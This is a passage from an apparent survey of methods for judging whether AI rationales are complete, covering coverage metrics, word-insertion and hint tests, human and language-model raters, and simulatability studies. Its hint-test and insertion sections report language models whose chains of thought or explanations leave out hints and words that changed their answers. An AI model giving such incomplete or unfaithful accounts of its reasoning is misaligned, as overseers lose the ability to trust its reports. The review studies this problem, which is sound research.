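The restaurant website's classifier is itself a logistic regression, so RACE happens to use the right list for it, but the list can be wrong for DeepSeek-R1, which is a different kind of model. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 labelled the same review and the day of the week had no effect on its label. The reference model would still put "Friday" on the list, because it learned from the same data that happy customers mention Fridays, and DeepSeek-R1's rationale would lose points for leaving out a word that had no influence. The reverse error is worse for an auditor. If DeepSeek-R1 relied on something the reference model doesn't use, such as the order of the clauses, the list would not contain it and no rationale could lose points for omitting it.

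Coverage would measure completeness if the two models relied on the same words, but RACE does not test whether they do. One could delete the five listed words, rerun DeepSeek-R1 and check whether its label or confidence changed, but this would test the words directly on the model being explained, and one would no longer need the reference model's list.

The difference between correct and wrong predictions doesn't help, because it could arise without any omissions. When DeepSeek-R1 mislabels a text, it has probably weighed the words differently from a reference model that learned the dataset's labels. Business and science news, for example, are often confused on AG News. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 labels a story about a chip maker's falling shares as science and technology, and mentions the shares in its rationale. If "shares" has a negative weight for that category in the reference model, the rationale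 has covered a contradicting word, but it might still be a full and accurate account of what DeepSeek-R1 did. Patil suggests that rationales "amplify misleading cues" when the model is wrong, which is possible, but coverage alone cannot distinguish that from a disagreement between two models.

Patil acknowledges several of these limits. A logistic regression captures only some of the cues that a language model may use, and misses meanings that depend on how words combine. (If the program discards "not" as a common word, as many do, it treats "not good" the same as "good".) Edit distance cannot fully capture equivalence of meaning. Five words per text may be too few when the evidence is spread widely, which could explain the low coverage on film reviews. Patil recommends checking the results against other sources, such as attribution methods and human annotations, and warns against reading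 too much into word overlap. A matching rule based on meaning would accept "excellent" as a substitute for "superb", but it would still compare the rationale with the reference model's words.

### Inserting a word and looking for it

In a stronger automatic test, the experimenter adds a factor to the input and observes its influence. The website's classifier labels the short review about generous portions and slow service negative without "on Friday" and positive with it, which shows, without a reference model, that inserting those words matters to the classifier. If the new rationale mentions only the generous portions, it omits the words that changed the label.

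Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced this test for free-text rationales. They searched for words that changed a model's prediction when inserted into the input, and called the new rationale unfaithful if it mentioned none of them. In one example, the model judges how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a musician in a black suit, and answers "neutral". After the experimenters insert "blue" before "suit", it answers "contradiction". That answer is sensible, but the model's explanation, "a man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the suit's colour.

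They tested four ways of training T5-base, a small, older language model, on three datasets. They inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or words from a second model trained to find insertions that would change the prediction. Of the insertions that changed the prediction, the rationales failed to mention 41% to 60% on a dataset of sentence pairs and 67% to 88% on two datasets of common-sense questions. The program searched only for the inserted words themselves, but one of the experimenters also read 800 cases and found no paraphrases, so the synonym problem that affects RACE was not important here.

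Most of these failures are omissions. The list of factors contains only the inserted word, so a rationale's completeness on that list is either 0 or 1. Atanasova and colleagues point out that a rationale that omits the inserted word may still truthfully report other factors. They add that the word could change the prediction indirectly, by making the model attend to a different part of the text, in which case a rationale that cited that part would be partly right. They assume that this is rare and leave it for others to check.

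The test also evaluates a rationale for an artificial input. It can show that a model tends to leave out influential words, but finding what is missing from the rationale for a real review still requires finding out which words in that review mattered.

### Mentioning everything

Siegel, Heess and colleagues pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that a model can pass the 2023 test by repeating its whole input as the rationale, because the rationale will then always contain the inserted word. They argued that a useful explanation has to mention influential words more often than words without influence. They also objected to counting only changes of label, because an insertion that moves a probability from 49% to 51% would count as influential while one that moves it from 1% to 49% would not.

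Their replacement measures influence by how far the model's probabilities shift. With *P* the probabilities before the insertion and *Q* those after it, the shift is:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over every label x

With two labels, this is the change in the probability of either one. For "on Friday" in the short review, the shift is 0.35. A model's score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. A correlation of 0 means that readers can infer nothing about a word's influence from whether it is mentioned, and 1 would be perfect.

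The two measures can rank the same results differently. Siegel and colleagues tested the largest Llama 2 model, released by Meta in 2023, on three datasets. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, its rationales left out 24.1% of the insertions that changed the answer, the lowest share of the three. But the correlation was only 0.083, because the rationales were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned harmless insertions nearly as often as influential ones. On the sentence pairs, the rationales left out more (29.3%), but the correlation was higher, at 0.411.

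For a study of completeness, I would keep the simpler figure, the share of influential insertions that a rationale mentions, because it measures omissions directly. The correlation also depends on how much the rationale includes unnecessarily.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) treats a rationale's mention of an inserted word as a guess that the word changed the label. It counts hits (influential insertions that the rationale mentions) separately from false alarms (mentions of insertions that changed nothing). The hit rate is the score from the 2023 test. The paper proves that a model can get a perfect hit rate even if its mentions are unrelated to influence, and that such a model cannot score above 0 on the correlation.

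They also found a weakness in their correlation. Random insertions rarely change a model's answer. On one of their datasets, only 1.4% changed the answer of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. When influential insertions are this rare, mentioning uninfluential ones lowers the correlation much more than omitting influential ones does. Suppose short rationales mention 40% of the influential insertions and 5% of the others, while long ones mention 80% and 40%. If 1.4% of insertions are influential, the paper's formula gives a correlation of 0.18 for the short rationales and 0.10 for the long ones. If half were influential, the correlations would be 0.42 and 0.41. The short rationales score higher in both cases, although they omit three times as many influential words.

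Their solution is to ask the same model for rationales of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for a model whose mentions are uninformative and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't depend on how rare the influential insertions are. Across 75 models, the larger ones in each family did better, but they still made striking omissions. Qwen 2.5, for example, was asked whether a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building implies that he is outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability that the text left this open. When the experimenters added the word "greyish" to describe the building, it gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning "greyish", although the original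 text also had him sweeping the ground.

Siegel and colleagues warn against extending the trend to cases where people would object to a model's real reasons. On common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones that people find acceptable. A model could score well on tests with random adjectives and still leave an applicant's religion out of its explanation for a decision that the religion influenced.

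Others have since used the test to compare methods of producing rationales and to train models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each input and measured how often each method's rationales omitted an influential one. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning an insertion that changed its decision or leaving out one that didn't. If insertions changed decisions as rarely as those above, a model could collect nearly all of this reward by never mentioning an insertion, so a training set would need a reasonable balance of insertions that change the decision and insertions that don't.

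### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The experimenter can insert a hint to the answer instead of an adjective, as Young did with exam questions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examined what such tests show about a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They gave three small models multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with a hint that pointed to a different answer from the one the model had chosen. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, hidden-looking metadata, or black squares that marked it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases, for every model, dataset and type of hint they examined.

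They used another language model, rather than a keyword search, to find the mentions, and its judgments agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time. A keyword search would count any mention of the hint as an acknowledgement, even if the model brought it up only at the end to compare it with an answer it had already reached.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have been too quick to call such reasoning unfaithful. Any account in words must compress what happens inside the model, so a missing hint may be an omission rather than a misrepresentation. To test this, they generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains of thought mentioned the hint. For the professor's opinion, this chance reached about 0.9 for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Generating more chains of thought made little difference for the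 metadata and the black squares.

A low rate of mention per attempt could produce the figure of 0.9. If each chain of thought had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. A user normally sees only one answer, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. The result supports distinguishing incomplete accounts from false ones, but it doesn't make any single account more complete.

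### Describing an input and using it

A mention can be irrelevant or even misleading, as in the rationale that dismissed Friday. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) avoid this problem by asking vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, for claims that can be checked. In one task, a model is given a film's poster and plot summary and names the genres. It then states which genres it would have named from the poster alone and from the plot summary alone. The researchers warn the model in the prompt that "describing an input is not the same as using it" and ask it to credit an input only if the answer would have been different without it.

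The experimenters then run the model on each input alone. If the plot alone leads to the same genres as the plot and poster together, the plot was enough. If neither input alone does, the answer needed both. The ten models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, claimed that only the plot would have been enough in 48.8% of cases, but this was true in 25.5%. They claimed that neither input would have been enough in 14.3% of cases, but this was true in 38.0%. These totals don't show how often individual claims were right, but they do show that the models attributed answers to single inputs too often. A rationale that attributes the answer to the plot alone when the poster also changed it is incomplete, even if it describes the poster in detail.

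In the other half of the study, the models were given only one of the two inputs and had to predict what they would answer with both. In the median combination of model and missing input, the model predicted that its genres would change in 9.6% of cases, but they changed in 70.1%. When models flagged the single input as insufficient, they were usually right, but they flagged only 13.9% of the cases in which the answer later changed.

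The 70.1% figure overstates the effect of the missing input, partly because adding or dropping one genre counts as a change. A looser rule lowered the figure only from 72.1% to 62.9% for the eight models with public weights. The self-assessment request was a bigger problem, because it changed the genres in more than half of the cases even when the inputs stayed the same. Javadov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same plain prompt on both sides, and still found changes in 60.6% of cases, while the models had predicted changes in 8.8%. They concede that some of these changes may come from general sensitivity to a different input rather than from the content of the poster or plot. The prompt had also told the models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that instruction for two models raised their predicted changes from 10.3% to 32.0%,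 still less than half of the actual 68.8%.

Another task avoids the problem with lists of genres because its answer is a single number. The models had to calculate the maximum flow through a network, which they received as a table, a drawing or both. The table and the drawing contain the same information, and the models almost never predicted that adding the second one would change their answer. In the median case, it changed 34.4% of the answers, because the models read the drawings much less reliably than the tables.

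The same approach would show that the claim that Friday made no difference is false, because the short review turns negative without the day. But the experimenters used only two factors, a poster and a plot summary, and chose them in advance. A written review has many more factors, and a model would have to make a separate claim about each.

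## Asking people and language models to rate completeness

Asking people whether a rationale is complete takes much less work than testing each factor. The raters need neither a reference model nor access to the classifier, and they will recognise "large helpings" as a paraphrase of "generous portions". Papers that propose a new way of generating rationales often include a small study of this kind. The meaning of the scores depends on what the researchers asked, and researchers have used the terms "completeness" and "coverage" for different questions.

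### The wording of the question

In *Towards Faithful Explanations*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that mark part of a text as the rationale. They compared their method with two earlier ones on 100 film reviews, and people scored the marked words from 1 to 5 for usefulness, completeness and fluency. The completeness question was "Do you think the selected rationales are enough for explaining the predicted labels?" A 5 meant the marked words were enough for the rater to get the correct label, a 4 that several relevant words were missing, a 3 that about as many important words were missing as were marked, and a 1 that no important words were marked.

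These descriptions mix two standards. The top score depends on whether the marked words are enough for the reader, while most of the lower scores depend on how many words are missing. Suppose the restaurant website marks "superb" and "generous". A rater can tell from those two words that the review is positive, and so give a 5. But a rater who knew the classifier's weights would see that "Friday" and "slow" are missing, as many words as are marked, and could give a 3 under the same instructions. The wording also switches from the predicted label to the correct one. When the classifier is wrong, a rationale that fully explains the mistake will not lead anyone to the correct label, so the rater has to guess which label to use.

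Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, had eight language models explain 600 jokes. They scored the 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5, once for accuracy and once for completeness. A 5 for completeness means "covering all relevant aspects and nuances", and a 3 means that the explanation gets the central joke but omits important details. The two scales correspond roughly to soundness and completeness. An explanation that correctly identifies the word a pun depends on, but doesn't give the word's two meanings, could score 5 for accuracy and about 2 for completeness. The scales overlap somewhat because a 4 for accuracy allows for "minor errors or omissions", so a rater could take a point off each score for the same omission.

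In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a claim and two pieces of evidence. The model judged whether the evidence supported the claim, then explained why it was uncertain. Participants ranked three explanations of the same case instead of scoring each one. For "coverage", the best explanation was the one that captured "all salient information in the input that matters for the fact check".

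*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) collected twelve attributes of a good rationale from earlier papers and used them to score answers to mathematical and logical questions. Its completeness item was "Does the rationale explain all necessary steps/evidence?"

| Study | What a complete explanation has to cover | Scale | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
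| Yue and colleagues | words in the review that bear on its label | 1 to 5 | people, ChatGPT |
| Loakman and colleagues | what makes the joke funny | 0 to 5 | one author, two students for a subset, one language model |
| Sun and colleagues | information that matters for checking the claim | ranking of three | 12 people recruited online |
| Li and colleagues | steps and evidence that the answer needs | 0 to 1 or 0 to 10 | three of the authors, three language models |

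A rater can find everything in the second column by reading the input or by knowing something about the world. None of it is a list of the factors that drove the model's output. That is appropriate for jokes, since the explanation is supposed to explain the joke and not the model, but it is a problem when someone treats this kind of score as evidence about a model. Li and colleagues have a separate attribute, faithfulness, which they define as support from "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence". But the language models that scored it received only the question and the rationale, so they could at most check whether the evidence supported the rationale.

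### What the scores showed

In the film-review study, people gave the new method an average completeness score of 3.88, compared with 3.78 and 3.53 for the two earlier methods. Yue and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how much their scores varied. If each method received 100 independent scores with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 0.14. The new method's lead of 0.10 over the second-best method could then easily be due to chance, but its lead of 0.35 over the weakest would probably be real.

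Inter-RAT, the method with the lowest score, has one component that selects words from the review and another that predicts the label from those words alone. Unselected words can affect the prediction only by influencing the selection. The rationale therefore includes everything the second component used, yet people rated it the least complete of the three. They were judging by their own reading of the review, in which other words also seemed important.

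Raters can also make the opposite error and judge a rationale complete when it leaves out something the classifier used. Yue and colleagues wanted to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts, such as a remark that a film "received a lukewarm response" on review sites. Their program treats a run of three or more words as a shortcut if a trained model selected it and human annotators did not. Suppose a classifier relies on such a phrase but the rationale leaves it out. A rater who shares the annotators' idea of what matters would not notice the omission.

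Each ranking in the fact-checking study included two explanations from Sun and colleagues' own methods and one from a baseline in which the model received only general instructions to point out conflicting or supporting evidence. Sun and colleagues' explanations came first for coverage 72.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the baseline. These percentages add up to almost exactly 100, so the first must count wins by either method. Sun and colleagues describe their explanations as winning about twice as often, but random rankings would also have put one of the two first 66.7% of the time. The result for coverage is a little better than that, and the result for overall quality, 67.8%, is barely better. They add that both methods ranked above the baseline, which is a fairer comparison than the pooled percentages.

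Li and colleagues asked which attributes explain why people prefer one answer to another. They trained a program to predict the preferred answer from the attribute scores, then used Shapley values to find which scores most influenced its predictions. When people rated the answers, completeness was the most influential of the twelve attributes on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, and the fourth most influential on MT-Bench, a set of test questions. With scores from three language models, completeness was among the top five in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

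People evidently like answers that raters consider complete. On Chatbot Arena, plausibility ranked just behind completeness in the human scores, and the instructions define it as sounding right "regardless of truth". Raters may well call an answer complete because it sounds convincing.

Other results also suggest that raters may not judge completeness separately. In the fact-checking study, the new methods came first between 68% and 76% of the time on all five criteria, which included consistency and lack of redundancy. In the film-review study, people put the three methods in the same order for usefulness, completeness and fluency. The better methods may have been better at everything, or raters may have formed one overall impression and reported it several times. Distinguishing between these explanations would require rationales that were good in one respect and bad in another, such as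 a fluent one with a known omission.

The joke study is more encouraging. Completeness scores were generally lower than accuracy scores for every model, so the raters could tell omissions from errors. They also did not simply reward length. Google's Gemini models wrote the shortest explanations with no apparent loss of completeness, although OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored highest, also wrote some of the longest.

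### How far raters agree

If two people give the same explanation very different scores, the scores depend more on the person than on the explanation. One author of the joke study rated all 4,800 explanations, which took about 40 hours, or 30 seconds each. Two computer science students then rated 320 of them again. To compare the scores, Loakman and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

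Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between raters about the same explanation, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the collection, whichever explanations they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agree no better than if the scores had been shuffled among the explanations, and a negative alpha means they agree less than that.

Suppose one person gives four restaurant rationales scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. If we measure disagreement by the squared difference, Dₒ is 1, because the two are always one point apart. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71. The ordinary correlation between the two people's scores is 1, because it isn't affected by the second person always being one point stricter. If we count all differences equally, alpha drops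 to −0.12, because the two never give the same rationale the same score. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured disagreement.

The joke study reports an alpha of 0.553 and a correlation of 0.795 for its completeness ratings. The alpha means that the raters disagreed about 45% as much as they would have if their scores had been shuffled. The higher correlation suggests that they ranked the explanations similarly but used the scale differently, although a strict measure of disagreement could produce the same gap. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends an alpha of at least 0.8, or about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Loakman and colleagues consider alphas between 0.4 and 0.6 good for a task with some inherent subjectivity.

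They also report that 84% of the completeness scores differed by no more than one point. How much agreement this shows depends on how widely the scores are spread. Two people picking at random from 3, 4 and 5 would be within one point of each other 78% of the time. A more useful figure is that the raters agreed 80.5% of the time on whether an explanation passed, meaning it scored at least 4 for both accuracy and completeness.

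The other studies give less information about agreement. Sun and colleagues describe agreement among their participants as "moderate to low" and attribute this to the task's difficulty. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of three annotators, all authors of the paper, and say that a larger study should measure agreement formally. Completeness is probably easier to judge for jokes, because someone who gets a joke already knows what the explanation should contain. Three students checked the 600 reference explanations that one of the authors had written, and fewer than 1% needed changes.

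More raters would make the average score more stable, but they would not correct a mistake that all of them make. Ten people rating rationales for the restaurant reviews might all give a 5 to every rationale that mentions the food and the portions, and a 2 to every rationale that mentions neither. Alpha would then be exactly 1, even though nobody had noticed that "Friday" was missing.

### A story without gaps

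One joke in Loakman and colleagues' collection refers to the Tide Pod Challenge of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat capsules of laundry detergent. The joke is that the manufacturer made enough money from this new teenage snack to advertise at the Super Bowl. GPT-4o Mini, a small language model, explained that teenagers are known for being messy eaters and that this had increased sales. The explanation leaves out the challenge, which is central to the joke, but it still makes sense, because messy teenagers need more detergent, so the company sells more and can afford expensive advertising. A rater who had never heard of the challenge would have little reason to take off points for completeness.

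Someone who rates a model's rationale usually can't see what drove the prediction, but can still judge whether the parts of the explanation connect. Korman and Khemlani's *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that this connection makes an explanation seem complete. If a link is missing, the reader has to keep several possibilities in mind, and the explanation seems incomplete. A chain in which A causes B and B causes C should therefore seem more complete than a set of unconnected causes, and people in the paper's experiments did prefer the chains.

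Compare two rationales for the long restaurant review:

- "The food was superb, so the customer enjoyed the evening and wrote a positive review."
- "The review contains the words 'superb', 'generous' and 'Friday'."

The first rationale is a chain and mentions one of the three words whose deletion changes the probability by at least 0.10. The second mentions all three but doesn't connect them. If Korman and Khemlani are right, many people would consider the first more complete, although its completeness is one third and the second's is 1. This is an extrapolation, because their experiments used short causal descriptions rather than explanations of classifiers. Such a preference would matter for the large class of models that add up weights, because their causes are separate by design and a rationale that joined them into a chain would misdescribe the model.

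A rater without access to the model can therefore notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons, but not when a factor such as "Friday" is missing from an explanation that makes sense without it.

Rationales written or marked by people are no safer as a standard. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied sufficiency and comprehensiveness to words that annotators had marked. They found that human rationales do not necessarily do well on these measures, even though researchers often use them as the correct answer. A model may not rely on the words that convince a person. Overlap with human rationales is still a standard score, and Yue and colleagues report it for every method they compare. High overlap shows that a model selects what people would select, but a complete rationale for a model that relies on "Friday" would have to differ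 from the human one.

In the fact-checking study, people and an automatic measure disagreed. Both of Sun and colleagues' methods use the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases that agree or conflict, such as one in the claim and one in the evidence, and put the three highest-scoring pairs in the prompt. The second method also increases the model's attention to those phrases as it writes. Its explanations mentioned more of the pairs (44% against 33% on health claims, and 28% against 20% on the other dataset) and did better on a faithfulness test adapted from Siegel and colleagues' correlation. However, participants ranked the first method slightly higher for overall quality.

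Sun and colleagues offer two reasons. Some of the extracted phrases were fragments, which made the text awkward, and the first method may have included points that participants thought important but were not among the three pairs. If the second reason is correct, the participants and the program checked the explanations against different lists. The participants' list was not necessarily worse, since attention weights are an imperfect guide to influence and three pairs may not be enough. But neither list was based on changing the input and observing the effect on the prediction.

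Raters may also overlook a real improvement. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) modified language models so that their explanations would draw on the most influential input words. They measured the effect with the word-insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues. Among inputs where an inserted word had changed the label, the share with an explanation that failed to mention such a word fell from 47.7% to 33.3% for one model on a dataset of sentence pairs.

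Three PhD students also rated 100 explanations from each model on a seven-point scale, according to Sun, whose doctoral thesis reprints the study. Coverage was one of the criteria. Yuan and colleagues summarise the ratings as showing less redundancy and better overall quality, but do not claim better coverage. The students rated ordinary explanations without knowing which words had influenced the model, so they could not directly check whether the model now left out fewer of those words.

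### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly give the same instructions to a language model, which can rate thousands of explanations in the time a person needs for a few dozen. Whether its scores can replace human ones depends on how researchers have checked them, and these checks vary widely.

Yue and colleagues had ChatGPT rate completeness on their five-point scale, and the three methods averaged 3.76, 3.88 and 3.94. Human raters put the methods in the same order, which Yue and colleagues take as further support for their method. This agreement is weak evidence, because two random orders of three methods would match one time in six. For fluency, people ranked Inter-RAT last but ChatGPT ranked another method last. ChatGPT's average completeness scores were also closer together, with a range of 0.18 compared with 0.35 for people. Yue and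 colleagues compare only averages, so ChatGPT could have disagreed with people about most individual reviews and still produced the same order.

Loakman and colleagues compared individual scores, which is a much better test. They had Qwen2.5-72B, a language model from Alibaba, rate all the joke explanations. For completeness, its agreement with the human scores had an alpha of 0.519 and a correlation of 0.602. They call this "substantial", although they describe the slightly higher alpha of 0.553 among people as "moderate". The model's alpha was close to the students', but its correlation was clearly lower, so it was worse at ranking explanations by completeness. The comparison also covers only jokes, and nearly all the human scores came from one person.

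Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data. Each model had to score all twelve attributes in one response and justify each score in a sentence or two, which makes it easy for a general impression to affect every score. On MT-Bench, a higher informativeness score made an answer more likely to be preferred when Gemini or the human annotators did the scoring, but less likely when GPT-4o or OLMo did. Completeness, as scored by OLMo, was the most influential attribute on MT-Bench but was not among the top five on Chatbot Arena. Li and colleagues recommend using several language models and reporting each one's results. They also say that measuring how consistent such raters are would take a more systematic study.

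Emmons and colleagues also use a language model as the rater. It scores whether a reader could reach the answer from a model's chain of thought, a property they call coverage. To check the rater, they had it score chains of thought that they had deliberately degraded. They then used it to score several of the leading models of 2025 on difficult questions, and the scores were high.

Degraded text is a sensible check because the experimenters know what they damaged, but it only tests whether a rater notices the loss of reasoning that the original text contained. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning about the rejected loan would probably score well for coverage even if religion had changed the decision, because its remarks on the applicant's debts are enough to lead a reader to the rejection. A rater could detect the omission of religion by comparing the decisions on both versions of the application,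 but not by reading one version more carefully.

Language models judge completeness better when they have a list of what the explanation should include. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns numerical attributions into a readable paragraph. One language model writes the paragraph, and another, which is also given the attributions, grades it on completeness and other qualities. On a validation set, the grader agreed with human labels 96% of the time. This task is far easier than judging completeness from the rationale alone, because the grader only has to check the paragraph against the list, and the human labelers could do the same.

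The results on RGDT-Bench show how much the list matters, since evaluator models that could not see the reference warrants did little better than guessing when both answers were correct. The program that used the references also made mistakes, but these were misreadings that people could find by comparing the response with the reference.

A grader with a list would also improve on RACE's matching rules, because it could recognise paraphrases and, with suitable instructions, refuse credit for "That it was a Friday made no difference". Its verdict would still be only as good as the list. *Explingo* uses a list of Shapley values, which can rank factors low when they matter only in combination, as they did for the bank's loan applicants. The 96% agreement doesn't measure that problem, because the grader and the human labellers started from the same attributions.

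## Testing whether a rationale lets people predict the model

Experimenters can also evaluate a rationale by asking participants to read it and predict what the model will output for some other input. They then score the predictions by running the model, so they don't need a list of influential words. Researchers call the ability to predict a model in this way simulatability, and they test it with two kinds of task.

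### New inputs and edited inputs

In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a new input. Suppose they have read several of the restaurant website's rationales, all about food and portions, and then see the review "Small portions on Friday". The classifier gives it a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, so it labels the review positive, but participants who rely on the rationales will predict a negative label.

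In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input together with its prediction and rationale, and then predict the output for an edited version. The short review "Generous portions on Friday, though service was slow" is also positive with a probability of 0.62. If its rationale is "The portions were generous", a reader who relies on that sentence would make these predictions:

| Edit | Probability of "positive" | Actual label | Reader's prediction |
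|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday" becomes "Tuesday" | 0.27 | negative | positive |
| "Generous" becomes "small" | 0.38 | negative | negative |
| "slow" becomes "prompt" | 0.82 | positive | positive |
| the review also praises the "superb" food | 0.92 | positive | positive |

The reader predicts the model's output incorrectly for the first edit, because the rationale omits "Friday", and correctly for the other three. The omission therefore causes one wrong answer in four, and would have caused none if the experimenters had not thought of changing the day.

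The question must also be sensitive enough. Deleting "Friday" from the long review changes the probability but not the label, so only a question about the probability would reveal the omission.

### Hase and Bansal's design

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that later studies have built on. They asked 32 undergraduates, who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, to predict the output of neural networks. Some networks labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and others used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

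The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

In both rounds of the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction.

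Hase and Bansal designed their tests to rule out easy ways of scoring well. Participants never saw explanations for the inputs they had to predict, because some explanations state the output; LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability. Participants had to answer every item, so a method could not look good by helping with only a few cases. For each label, the model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so someone who only judged whether a review was positive would match the model half the time. Half of the edits changed the model's prediction, so repeating its original prediction would also be right half the time.

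They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists influential features with their weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a word, that nearly guarantees the same prediction. Prototype is itself a classifier, which labels an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits, the last of which changes the prediction. Composite combines all four. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the explanations. The first two columns split the 2,166 answers by type of data, and the last two split them by type of test.

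| | Film reviews | Personal details | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The 95% intervals extend 8 to 13 points on either side of these figures. Only LIME's change on personal details and Prototype's change in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because twenty comparisons would be expected to produce about one significant result by chance.

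Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations because they changed nothing else between the rounds. But participants were also seeing the same material a second time, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Practice could therefore account for a few points, though not much more, since most of the figures changed little.

Composite explanations contained the most information but did not clearly improve participants' predictions on either kind of data. Participants still rated them among the best at showing "why the system thought what it did". In general, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This is another reason to distrust ratings of completeness, although the interval does not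 rule out a modest relationship.

One film review from the study shows how an explanation can mention the right words and still mislead. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. When "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", the label changed to negative. After seeing an explanation, participants predicted the new label correctly in only 7 of 13 answers. LIME listed all three words but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so its explanation gave little reason to expect the label to change. A metric such as RACE would still count all three words as covered if they were on its list.

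### Explanations that language models write

Hase and Bansal tested explanations produced by algorithms separate from the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models wrote for their own answers. The models answered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They explained each answer in two ways, as a chain of thought and as a justification written afterwards.

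The study, from January 2026, compared seven sets of follow-up questions. Three language models each wrote one set. Hong and Roth based the other four on principles of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice:

- A presupposition flip changes an assumption behind the question. "Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan?" becomes a question about a world in which the sea is 4,000 metres higher.
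- A lexical substitution replaces the main term with a synonym or a more general word.
- A scalar adjustment makes a word such as "all" stronger or weaker, as when "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- A contextualization adds one or two relevant facts to the question.

Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups for 50 of the original questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The last column below gives the share of follow-ups across the whole study that changed the model's answer.

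| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | 53% |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | 35% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | 40% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | 40% |

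Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 answers of each type, that is about 14 more correct answers in 700. If the answers were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 2.6 points, so an increase this small could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If these volunteers are typical, explanations make people feel that they understand a model even when they don't get much better at predicting it.

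People did best on the three types of question that changed the model's answer least often. Someone who always predicted the original answer would have been right about 60% to 65% of the time on these types and about half the time on the rest. Hase and Bansal's balancing would have removed this difference.

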